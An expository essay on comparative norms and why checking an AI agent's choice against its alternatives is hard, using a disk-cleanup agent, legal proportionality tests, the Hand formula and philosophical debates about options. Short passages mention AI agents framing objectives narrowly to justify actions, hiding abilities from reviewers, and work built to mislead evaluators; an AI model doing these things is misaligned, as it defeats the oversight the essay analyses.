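# Comparative norms: judging an agent by the alternatives it had

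## Norms that compare options, and why checking is thought easier than doing

Under a comparative norm, whether an action complies depends on what else the agent could have done. A norm is any standard people use to judge whether conduct complies, such as a statute, a professional duty, a company policy, or an instruction written for an AI system. Comparative norms are common in law and in everyday life. A government that restricts a right may have to show that no milder measure would have achieved its aim, and an employer may have to consider whether some affordable change to a workplace would let a disabled employee keep working. Answering either question requires looking at the alternatives as well as at what the government or the employer did.

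A judge can apply a threshold norm, unlike a comparative one, without considering what else the agent could have done. For example, to apply "Do not delete files without permission", the judge needs to know whether the agent deleted files and whether someone had given permission, but not what the agent's alternatives were.

A norm is comparative if its verdict on an action can change when the agent's other options change but the action and its consequences stay the same. Let *O* be the option set, the actions that count as available to the agent at the time of choice, and let *h*(*a*) be the expected harm of an action *a*. The norm "take the least harmful option" permits *a* exactly when *h*(*a*) ≤ *h*(*b*) for every *b* in *O*. The norm "cause no more than $500 of expected harm" permits *a* exactly when *h*(*a*) ≤ 500. Only the first condition depends on *O*, so only the first norm is comparative.

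Sometimes the option set is short and easy to list. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, and a clerk booking a room may have four free slots. A setting is open-ended when nobody can list the option set in advance, as when an AI agent has a computer and internet access. If 200 commands were worth considering at each step of a five-step task, the agent would have 200⁵, or 320 billion, possible sequences. The figure of 200 is arbitrary, since the agent can also write a new program or send someone an email.

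### The full disk

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs commands to carry out a task, looks after a company's server. The disk is full, and a nightly job needs 50 GB of free space before it can start. The agent deletes some old backups. There is a 5% chance that the company will need those backups, and losing them would then cost $40,000, so the expected harm is 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000. The agent had at least two alternatives. It could have compressed the server's log files, which would have delayed the job slightly, or it could have asked the administrator and held the job until morning.

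| Option | What it involves | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 5% chance of a $40,000 loss | $2,000 |
| Ask and wait | The job starts in the morning | $300 |
| Compress logs | The job starts after a short delay | $20 |

A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent obeyed "do not delete files without permission" can go through the log of its commands, by hand or with a short script, pick out each one that deletes a file, and look for a permission that covers it. One pass is enough, even if the log runs to ten thousand lines. The check requires a complete log, and people may disagree about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it, or whether "clean up the server" was permission. These difficulties are all about what the agent did and what people had told it.

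Suppose the same reviewer applies the norm "take the least harmful effective option", where an option is effective if the job gets its 50 GB. The log records the deletion but doesn't mention compression, because the agent never compressed any files. A reviewer who knows servers may well think of compression, and then the deletion immediately looks bad. But if the agent had compressed the logs, it would be harder to confirm that this was the least harmful effective option. Compression does less harm than the other two options in the table, but the agent may have had options that the table leaves out. The server may also hold a cache of downloaded packages that the agent could have cleared without doing any harm, or there may be a second disk with enough space, or the job may have a setting under which it needs only 10 GB. To confirm that the agent complied, the reviewer has to be sure that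 no effective option would have cost less than $20, including options nobody has thought of, and the log contains no evidence about that.

The reviewer also needs to know how harmful each option was, which the log doesn't record either. Deletion would have been less harmful than compression only if the chance of needing the backups were below 0.05% ($20 divided by $40,000). Waiting to see whether anyone needs the backups is a poor substitute for estimating that chance, because in 95% of such cases nobody does and the agent appears to have done no harm.

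The comparative norm is worth keeping alongside the permission rule, even though a single rule would be simpler, because the two catch different mistakes. If the administrator had once told the agent that it may delete old backups whenever it likes, the agent would have followed the permission rule while choosing an option a hundred times as harmful as compression. An agent that clears a worthless temporary file without asking breaks the permission rule, though it may have done the best thing available. People usually write comparative norms because they cannot foresee which specific acts to forbid.

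### Easier to check than to do

Generation is producing an action that complies with a norm. Checking, which much of the literature calls "verification", is deciding whether a given action complies. Many computer science and AI researchers think checking is generally easier than generation.

Sudoku is the usual illustration. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) uses it to explain to general readers that finding the solution can be painstaking, while checking a completed puzzle takes seconds. The checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes in a standard grid contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that nobody has altered the digits printed at the start. Trying every way of filling 50 empty cells would mean going through 9⁵⁰ combinations, a number with 48 digits. Good solvers do far better than that, and a computer finishes a newspaper puzzle almost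 instantly. The gap becomes serious with larger grids, because the time to check grows modestly while the time that known methods need to solve the hardest grids grows much faster.

Computer scientists make this precise with certificates, short pieces of evidence that let a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search behind it. For the claim "this puzzle has a solution", the filled-in grid is a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

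The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", and Cuffaro and Hagar (2024), in *Notes to Quantum Computing*, explain the connection. Imagine a machine that could choose the right certificate from among all the possible ones. It would have nothing left to do but check it, so it would solve the problem about as fast as an ordinary machine checks a solution. Real computers have no such ability, and in general they have to search. (The definition guarantees nothing about "no" answers; the problems in which those have short certificates form a class called coNP.)

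P is the class of problems that a computer can solve, not just check, in a similarly limited time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and most computer scientists believe they differ. P ≠ NP was still unproven on 24 November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve some NP problems. He then raised it by one point when both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications.

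The conjecture that P ≠ NP gives only limited support to the general view that checking is easier than doing. If true, it would show that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but not that any particular task is one of them, and a problem with no known fast solution can turn out to have one. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that testing whether a number is prime was known to be in NP by the mid-1970s, and that three computer scientists in Kanpur showed it was also in P by finding a fast method in 2002. More importantly, P and NP contain only problems that someone has stated exactly. Most of what people ask of a lawyer, a contractor or an AI agent is not stated that way, so the case for easy checking outside mathematics has to rest on other evidence.

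### Supervising work that people could not produce

The question matters for AI because developers train and supervise many systems by judging their outputs. A company can pay people to write or recognise good answers while the tasks are easy, but eventually the tasks become too hard for that. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that proposed remedies commonly have the human evaluate, which should be easier, with help from AI.

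Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, explains this reasoning in more detail, in defence of the strategy OpenAI was then following. An AI system attempts a task, and a person assesses the attempt with the help of another AI system. Training on these assessments produces a more capable system, which can then help people assess harder tasks. If checking work is easier than producing it, a person with an AI assistant keeps an advantage over an AI system about as capable as the assistant. Leike does not expect the process to continue indefinitely, but he wants it to go far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do safety research, by assessing results that people might not have reached themselves.

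Leike's evidence goes well beyond NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a match that they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones that they could not build. Employers assess staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. His most specific figures are for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each), yet separate reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is some evidence that a short review can detect real features of the work, but it is weaker than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees would often agree by chance, and because agreement does not show that the reviewers were right. Leike makes a narrower claim, that reviewers can judge whether a paper is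 good enough for NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

He also gives cases in which checking is hard. Few people can test a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and he observes that poor products often flood such markets. It is easier to write one's own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to mislead the evaluator may be much harder to assess than honest work. Critics go further and doubt that checking is easier than doing for most of what people delegate.

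Where answers are easier to check than to produce, developers can train a system by rewarding the right ones. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, considers the difference between solving and verifying one of the most important ideas in AI, now that this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, works across many kinds of task. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives everyday examples with language models: a programmer can run generated code against tests, a proof assistant can check a generated proof, and anyone can click on a link to see whether the page exists.

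A recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement, and separate programs then checked the proof. Two organisations from the Lean community certified the proof of the classical hypothesis the day after its release. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said that no human yet fully understood it.

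This case fulfils the hope that people can supervise very capable systems. People confirmed in a day a result that mathematicians had failed to reach for more than 160 years. But they used the checking programs only to test whether each step of one proof follows and whether the last line states the right theorem. They could not have learned from the same 17 million lines whether the proof was the shortest possible, because that would have required knowing something about all the shorter proofs that Alpöge and Claude did not write.

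Many ordinary questions are comparative. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on how far people can rely on work they delegate, one participant asks which fridge would be best to buy and admits to having no idea how to write a test that only the best fridge would pass. Part of the trouble is that shoppers do not know exactly what they value. In the disk case, the values are clear, since the harms are in dollars and the aim is 50 GB of free space. Yet the reviewer still cannot confirm from the agent's log that compressing the files was the least harmful way to free that space. People hope to supervise AI agents because checking is thought easier than doing, but it is an open question whether that hope survives when the norm is comparative and nobody can list the options.

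## What different comparative norms require

To check whether an agent's action was better than doing nothing, a person needs to know about only that one alternative. Other comparative norms, such as "take the least harmful option", require knowing about every alternative the agent had. Lawyers have long used tests of both kinds.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Courts and regulators apply the principle of proportionality to measures that burden people or companies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains the EU version of the principle in the context of testing AI models. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose. Evaluations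 take staff time and computing power, and some require access to sensitive parts of a model, so the regulator has to decide which ones it can fairly demand.

Let *e*(*a*) be the effectiveness of a measure *a* and *c*(*a*) its burden. An evaluation's effectiveness is the information it provides about the risk. A measure is suitable if *e*(*a*) ≥ *m*, where *m* is some minimum effectiveness. This is a threshold norm, since whether a measure is suitable doesn't depend on other measures.

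A measure is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The benefit is the difference the measure makes, so the checker needs to know about one alternative, a baseline in which nobody adopted it. Mougan and colleagues weigh the burden relative to the company's size and capacity, so the same measure can be balanced for one company but not another.

A measure is necessary if no other option is at least as effective and less burdensome. In symbols, *a* is necessary exactly when the option set *O* contains no *b* with *e*(*b*) ≥ *e*(*a*) and *c*(*b*) < *c*(*a*). The checker now has to know about every option that is at least as effective as *a*. (The search for a less discriminatory hiring test that serves the employer equally well has the same form.)

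HonestCyberEval and BountyBench, two of the evaluations that Mougan and colleagues discuss, both test whether an AI model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software. HonestCyberEval makes the task easier by showing the model the segments of code that contain planted flaws. It takes few resources to run, and a model that fails it probably poses little risk, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers a wider range of tasks, but it requires setting up several systems and uses more computing power.

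Suppose that HonestCyberEval takes 5 days of staff time and scores 4 out of 10 for information, while BountyBench takes 20 days and scores 7. (These figures are invented.) If these are the only options, both are necessary, because neither has an alternative that provides at least as much information in less staff time. If somebody then develops a longer version of HonestCyberEval that takes 12 days and also scores 7, BountyBench is no longer necessary, even though BountyBench itself hasn't changed.

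Comparing evaluations is harder than a single score suggests. If one evaluation is more realistic and another more rigorous, neither may be at least as effective as the other in every respect, and then both pass. Mougan and colleagues think regulators will need several measures of information, plus a judgement about which differences matter. They also consider a third and apparently more expensive method, CyberGym, and conclude that each of the three includes some necessary evaluations, because the other two cannot match those evaluations at a lower burden. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it establishes necessity only among these three methods, and a fourth could overturn the conclusion.

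The result also depends on how the checker describes the objective. In the disk case, suppose that deleting the backups freed 80 GB and that compressing the logs would have freed 55 GB. If the objective was to let the nightly job start, compression was just as effective and less harmful, so deletion was unnecessary. If the objective was to free as much space as possible, compression was less effective, so it doesn't show that deletion was unnecessary. An agent that describes its own objective can make almost any action count as necessary by describing the objective narrowly enough.

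### Precautions and accommodations

Courts judge negligence by whether someone failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a US appeals court considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's liability depended on whether *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the size of the loss. Lawyers call this the Hand formula.

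Suppose an attendant costs $10 a day, an unattended barge has a 0.1% chance of breaking loose each day, and the loss would be $25,000. The expected loss is $25 a day. If an attendant would prevent four out of five of these accidents, the owner could remove $20 of risk for $10, and leaving the barge unattended is negligent. In a sheltered harbour where the chance is 0.02%, an attendant would remove $4 of risk for the same $10, and the owner may do without one. Hand's *PL* is the whole expected loss, so it is the right figure to compare with the cost of a precaution only when the precaution would remove all of the risk.

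Let *c*(*p*) be the cost of a precaution *p* that the agent did not take, and let *r*(*p*) be the expected loss it would have removed. The agent was negligent if *c*(*p*) < *r*(*p*) for at least one such precaution, and careful otherwise. A critic can therefore show negligence by identifying one precaution that meets this condition, while fully showing care requires checking every precaution the agent could have taken. In court, however, the claimant usually has to name a specific precaution.

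An agent can take every precaution worth adding and still miss the best option. Suppose the owner spends $6 a day on stronger mooring lines, which cut the $25 risk by 60%, to $10. Adding an attendant would then remove $8 of risk for $10, so the owner is not negligent for going without one. But counting both spending and remaining risk, an attendant with ordinary lines would have cost $15 a day, and the stronger lines alone cost $16. The owner therefore passes if the checker considers only additions to the stronger lines, but fails by $1 a day if the checker also considers replacing them.

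Reasonable accommodation is an even more lenient norm. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US employer must accommodate a qualified disabled employee unless doing so would cause undue hardship, and the employer may choose among the accommodations that work. If a cashier cannot stand for a whole shift, the employer might provide a stool, shorten the shifts or offer a desk job. If the stool lets the cashier do the job, the employer has met the requirement, whether or not the desk job would have been better.

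If the employer refuses every accommodation, the checker has much more to verify. The refusal complies only if every effective accommodation would have caused undue hardship, so the employee can show a violation by identifying one that wouldn't have, such as a $40 stool. To confirm that the refusal was justified, the checker would have to rule out the stool, the shorter shifts, the desk job and anything else that might have worked.

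| Norm | The action *a* complies when | Alternatives the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | *e*(*a*) ≥ *m* | None |
| Balancing | The burden of *a* does not clearly outweigh its benefit over the baseline | One |
| Necessity | No *b* in *O* has *e*(*b*) ≥ *e*(*a*) and *c*(*b*) < *c*(*a*) | All that are at least as effective |
| Negligence | No untaken precaution *p* has *c*(*p*) < *r*(*p*) | All precautions |
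| Accommodation, if the employer grants one | *a* is effective | None |
| Accommodation, if the employer refuses all | Every effective *b* in *O* would cause undue hardship | All that are effective |

### What AI developers ask of their models

AI developers also publish norms for their models, and these mix the same forms. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a user with a crowded inbox asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. OpenAI says a model that simply starts doing so violates the rules, while one that offers to show the user a list first and to archive the emails complies. OpenAI objects that the first model, although it did what the user asked, ignored side effects that the list and the archive would have reduced.

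In *Claude's Constitution*, written for Anthropic's Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations. They acknowledge that clear rules "make violations easier to identify" and that relying on judgement gives up some predictability and "evaluability".

Both documents contain norms that require the best option, norms that require an improvement on a baseline, and thresholds.

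| Operative words | Source | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|
| "minimize side effects" | OpenAI | Best-option |
| "narrowly tailor actions to meet the established objective" | OpenAI | Best-option, close to necessity |
| "proportionate to the established objectives" | OpenAI | Better-than-baseline, if it means balancing |
| "No exceptions apply" (to staying within the agreed scope) | OpenAI | Threshold |
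| "identify the best possible action" | Askell and colleagues | Best-option |
| "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" | Askell and colleagues | Better-than-baseline, with refusal as the baseline |
| "things we think Claude should never do" | Askell and colleagues | Threshold |

Some of these classifications are debatable. If OpenAI uses "proportionate" as EU lawyers do, the term includes necessity, so its norm belongs with the best-option norms. Askell and colleagues say they want Claude to be able to identify the best action, which is a hope about its abilities as much as a standard for judging its actions.

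The constitution relies on a threshold for some of the most drastic things an AI system could do. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority to stop or correct it, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. A best-option norm would let Claude resist whenever resistance looked best, and anyone checking its conduct would have to decide whether resistance really was best. With the threshold, they only have to find out whether Claude undermined those with that authority.

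The OpenAI wording in the table dates from October 2025, and the company has since revised the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version published on 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including harm minimisation. The principle on side effects, the document's main comparative norm, used to be a root-level principle, which users cannot override. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it is now a user-level principle with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs, so a user can explicitly set it aside. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi regrets the demotion but passes on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice.

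The limits on an agent's scope remain strict. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version in which a model has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. The model may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. A reviewer can check from the receipts whether the model stayed within both limits, without knowing which other hotels had rooms.

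### Whether there is always a best option

Best-option norms assume that a best option exists. One does when the option set is finite and each option's harm is a single number, as in the disk case. If two options tie for the least harm, either complies. There may be no best option if the agent can always do slightly better, for example by running one more free check that halves the remaining risk. Even a short list may have no best option if the checker compares options two at a time.

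Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply necessity by treating two evaluations as equally effective when the difference in information is negligible, and then requiring only the less burdensome one. If an evaluation has 100 tasks, a version with 99 is less burdensome and practically as informative, so the full version is unnecessary. The 99-task version is unnecessary for the same reason, and so on down to the minimum that suitability requires. Each cut loses a negligible amount of information, but the final evaluation may provide far less than the one with 100 tasks.

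This sequence ends, but *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a medical example, with hypothetical probabilities, in which the comparisons run in a circle. A patient has latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and a doctor can give no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Interrupted or ineffective treatment can leave the patient with a drug-resistant infection. The six possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant TB, multidrug-resistant TB, latent TB, recovery with side effects, and recovery without them.

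| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1/6) | Latent TB (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant TB (1/2) | Recovery with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant TB (5/6) | Recovery without side effects (1/6) |

In the counterfactual sense, a treatment harms a patient who ends up worse off than they would have been under the alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so a trial can only put limits on the share of patients harmed. Half of patients given strong antibiotics develop extensively drug-resistant TB. Compared with no treatment, the antibiotics harm those in this half who would otherwise have had latent TB and benefit those who would otherwise have died. The latter may make up as much as a sixth of all patients, so strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and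 benefit the rest.

Replacing strong antibiotics with weak ones again harms between a third and a half of patients, namely those who would have recovered with side effects and now have multidrug-resistant TB. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients, by turning latent TB into multidrug-resistant TB, so by the same rule the doctor would then go back to no treatment.

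If a norm requires the doctor to choose an option that no alternative beats in this way, the doctor cannot comply, because every option has an alternative that beats it. If the only options had been strong antibiotics and no treatment, the doctor could have complied by choosing strong antibiotics. Once weak antibiotics are also available, choosing strong ones breaches the norm, even though choosing weak ones would breach it too.

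Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to counting patients without weighing how much each one gains or loses. Strong antibiotics save a sixth of patients from death and weak antibiotics may spare a sixth some side effects, but the rule gives these benefits equal weight. They built the example to show the problem as cleanly as possible, and the problem does not arise when there are only two outcomes, such as survival and death. But the circle persists under a wide range of assumptions about how the patients' outcomes are related.

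Some researchers give harms more weight than benefits, in keeping with the medical maxim "do no harm". If a harm counts more than twice as much as a benefit, a doctor who currently gives no treatment should not switch to either antibiotic, and a doctor who currently gives strong antibiotics should keep giving them. The extra weight stops both doctors from switching treatments in a circle, but it also means that current practice decides which treatment a patient gets.

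Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. The checker gives each outcome a number for how good it is, averages those numbers for each treatment, weighted by probability, and prefers the treatment with the highest average. Because each treatment has one number, the ranking cannot be circular. An ordinary trial can also supply the probabilities, since nobody needs to know what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

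The drawback is that somebody has to choose the numbers. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. On a scale of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, which puts both kinds of recovery far above any form of TB, strong antibiotics average 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. On a scale of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, which puts latent TB close to recovery, the order reverses, with no treatment averaging about 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong antibiotics 5. Both scales keep the agreed order of the outcomes, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments. Two reviewers using these scales would disagree about whether a doctor who prescribed strong antibiotics had chosen the best treatment, and more trial data would not settle the disagreement.

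## Which alternatives an agent had

A reviewer who applies a comparative norm must first settle which options the agent had. Hedden's philosophy thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), points out that working out what someone ought to do means determining their options and then ranking them, and that philosophers have studied the ranking far more than the options. Little seems to have changed since, as *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, still describes philosophical work on where options come from as scarce.

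### Four meanings of "could have"

A reviewer who says that an agent could have done something else may mean only that the other action was physically possible. The coding agent with the full disk can send any text to the server, including the administrator's password. With the password, it could have moved the backups to another machine with almost no downside. But the agent didn't know the password, so typing it would have been a lucky guess. If lucky guesses counted as options, hardly any action would be the best one available.

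A stricter meaning is that the agent had the ability to take the alternative, so it would probably have succeeded if it had tried. The agent was able to compress the logs if the server had a compression program and the agent had permission to run it. The reviewer may also require that the agent knew of its ability, which would excuse an agent that wrongly believed the program was missing. Or the reviewer may count only what the agent would have carried through. Asking the administrator and waiting until morning would then not count for an agent that knew how to do so but would have given up after ten minutes and deleted the backups.

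Hedden describes a hiker, Jane, who is able to wade across a creek but seriously doubts that she can, because the water is fast and reaches her mid-thigh. Crossing would save her a detour, but Hedden denies that she ought to cross, since it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back.

Philosophers use "the subjective ought" for what a person ought to do given their own beliefs. The objective ought depends on all the relevant facts, including those the person doesn't know. If you give a friend rat poison in the justified belief that it is a painkiller, you do what you subjectively ought to do but not what you objectively ought to do. People who review an AI agent may be interested in either. An engineer who wants to improve the agent needs to know whether it was able to do better. Someone deciding whether it chose badly also needs to know what information it had.

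### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent's alternatives include actions it could complete but wouldn't. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman devised in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986 with a version about a book review. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student about to give a job talk asks the professor to review the paper. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would never get round to it.

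Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than agreeing. Both sides can accept that she is able to agree and then review the paper, and that she may well know this. They disagree about whether doing so should count as an option when she wouldn't carry it through.

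The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. On this view, the professor ought to agree however badly the student would suffer if she didn't review the paper, although a friend who knew her would surely advise her to decline. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and do the review, and perhaps a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't do it. They add that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

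Actualism, on the other hand, seems to let people off because of their own faults. The professor has no duty to help the student, simply because she would neglect it. In a more extreme example, a murderer could avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today. This kind of objection is the more worrying one for people who review AI agents, because an agent that would botch every careful option could comply with a best-option norm by taking a careless one.

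Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think the answer depends on which options one is comparing. The professor ought to decline if the options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and review the paper if the options are whole courses of action. To hold both views, they have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

Hedden wants a single answer to the question of which options a person has. He argues that people must be able to take each of their options, must believe they are able to, and must have the same options as anyone else with the same beliefs and desires. He concludes that a person's options are the decisions they can make now. He draws on a prominent theory that people can't decide to do something if they believe they wouldn't carry it out. On this theory, a professor who is asked for a review but expects to procrastinate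 can't decide to agree and then do it. She can decide to agree and leave open whether she will do it, or decide to decline, and declining has the better expected result. Hedden thinks she may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, but not for declining.

This gives the reviewer a single option set, but the set depends on what the agent believes about itself. An AI agent that underestimated its reliability would have fewer options than an equally able but more confident one, and the reviewer would have to find out what each believed. *What Are Our Options?* takes a related approach, restricting options to what the agent can secure at the time. If the professor would fail to do the review whatever she intended now, she cannot secure the option of agreeing and then doing it.

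Most of this debate assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative to actualism and possibilism for those who think that free choice requires an open future. A reviewer judging an AI agent often has only a probability, because the same agent may finish a task in some runs and abandon it in others. Suppose that a first-rate offer is worth 10 to the student, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. If the professor would do the review with probability *p*, agreeing is worth 10*p* on average, which beats declining when *p* is above 0.6. Unlike a professor, an AI agent can be rerun from the same starting point to estimate *p*.

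### Tokens, commands and plans

An AI agent's language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Some of these tokens form tool calls, such as commands to a server, and a series of tool calls carries out a plan. The reviewer has to choose whether to compare individual tokens, tool calls or whole plans.

The model most literally chooses tokens, but they make poor options to compare because a token seldom does any harm by itself. The first token of a command may determine whether the agent deletes or compresses something, but the amount of harm depends on the tokens the model would write next. A reviewer who compared tokens would have to settle the dispute between actualists and possibilists for every token.

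Commands are easier to compare, but the verdict can still depend on how finely the alternatives are divided. Suppose that compressing the logs safely takes three commands, which pause the logging, compress the files and restart the logging. The expected harm of running all three is $20, as before. But this agent would forget to restart the logging, so the company would have no record of later faults, and the expected harm would be $3,000. Suppose also that if the agent hadn't done what it did, it would have left the disk full.

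| What the reviewer compares | The agent deleted the backups ($2,000) | The agent asked and waited ($300) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it or not doing it | Complies | Complies |
| First commands | Breach | Complies |
| Whole plans | Breach | Breach |

If the reviewer compares whole plans, pausing, compressing and restarting costs $20, so both deleting and asking violate the norm "take the least harmful effective option". If the reviewer compares first commands by what would have followed them, pausing the logging leads to $3,000 of harm, and asking is the best option. If the reviewer compares deleting with not deleting, deleting complies with the norm, because otherwise the agent would have left the disk full and the job would not have run.

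That last comparison has what philosophers call the lumping problem. It treats all the other options as one and judges them by whichever the agent would have taken. A reviewer should avoid it because it hides the options of compression and asking. It is harder to choose between comparing first commands and comparing whole plans. An agent that is going to forget the restart does better to ask, but a reviewer who compares only first commands will never fault the agent for forgetting. The reviewer should probably record both that asking was sensible for an agent with this fault and that somebody should fix the fault. Comparing whole plans is also difficult because even a five-step task can have 320 billion of them.

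### Abilities that need a better prompt

Suppose the agent never considers compression when it is told only to free 50 GB. When it is also told to prefer changes it can undo, it compresses the logs in nine runs out of ten. Was it able to compress them on the night it had the shorter instructions?

Goldman suggested in 1978 that someone is able to do something later if they would do it, supposing they wanted to now. The agent seems to pass this test, because the extra sentence changed its aims but contained no information about compression. If the longer prompt had spelled out the three commands, the agent's success would be weaker evidence of ability, because the prompt might have supplied knowledge the agent lacked. A stricter standard counts only what the agent would have carried through. By that standard, compression was not an option that night under either explanation, because the agent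 never compressed anything with the shorter instructions.

Further training changes the agent itself. Someone who has never studied Portuguese could not have answered a letter in Portuguese yesterday, even if a year of lessons would have taught them how. Likewise, a model could not have used a skill that it would acquire only through months of training. The training was an option for the developer, however, and the better prompt was an option for the company that deployed the agent. A reviewer who clears the agent may therefore still find that the developer or the company had a better alternative.

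It isn't always clear whether training has created an ability or revealed one. If a model compresses files competently after seeing five examples, it had probably learned most of the skill already. Researchers have to test for such hidden abilities. A reviewer who counts only the abilities an agent displays gives the agent a reason to hide some.

### Measuring blame

An agent that ignored an easy alternative seems more at fault than one that ignored a difficult alternative, but both would get the same verdict of "breach". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a degree of blameworthiness, a number from 0 to 1 that measures an agent's blame for a particular bad outcome. The number depends on all the actions the agent could have taken instead.

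For each alternative *b*, let *d*(*b*) be the amount by which *b* would have reduced the probability of the bad outcome, or 0 if it would not have reduced it. Let *x*(*b*) be the extra cost of *b* compared with the action taken, or 0 if *b* would have cost no more. The agent's blame relative to *b* is

*d*(*b*) × (*N* − *x*(*b*)) / *N*

and its overall blame is the maximum of this over every *b* in the option set. *N* is a number that determines how far cost excuses the agent. It has to be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, the reduction in probability is 1, but the extra cost may be close to *N*, in which case Bob's blame is close to 0.

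In the disk case, the bad outcome is that the company needs the backups and no longer has them. The probability of this was 0.05 if the agent deleted the backups and 0 under either alternative. The extra costs are the costs of delay, $20 for compressing the logs and $300 for asking. *N* is 1,000, and only options that would have let the job run count.

| Alternative | Reduction in probability | (*N* − extra cost) / *N* | Blame |
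|---|---|---|---|
| Compress logs | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| Ask and wait | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |

The agent's blame for the loss is therefore 0.049. If it could not have compressed the logs, its blame would fall to 0.035, even though it did the same thing and took the same risk.

The formula does not include the $40,000 that the company stands to lose. It uses the probability of the outcome, so the size of the loss can affect the result only through the choice of *N*. If the reviewer sets *N* at 1,000,000 because the loss is so serious, both alternatives give almost exactly 0.05, and whether the agent could have compressed the logs makes little difference.

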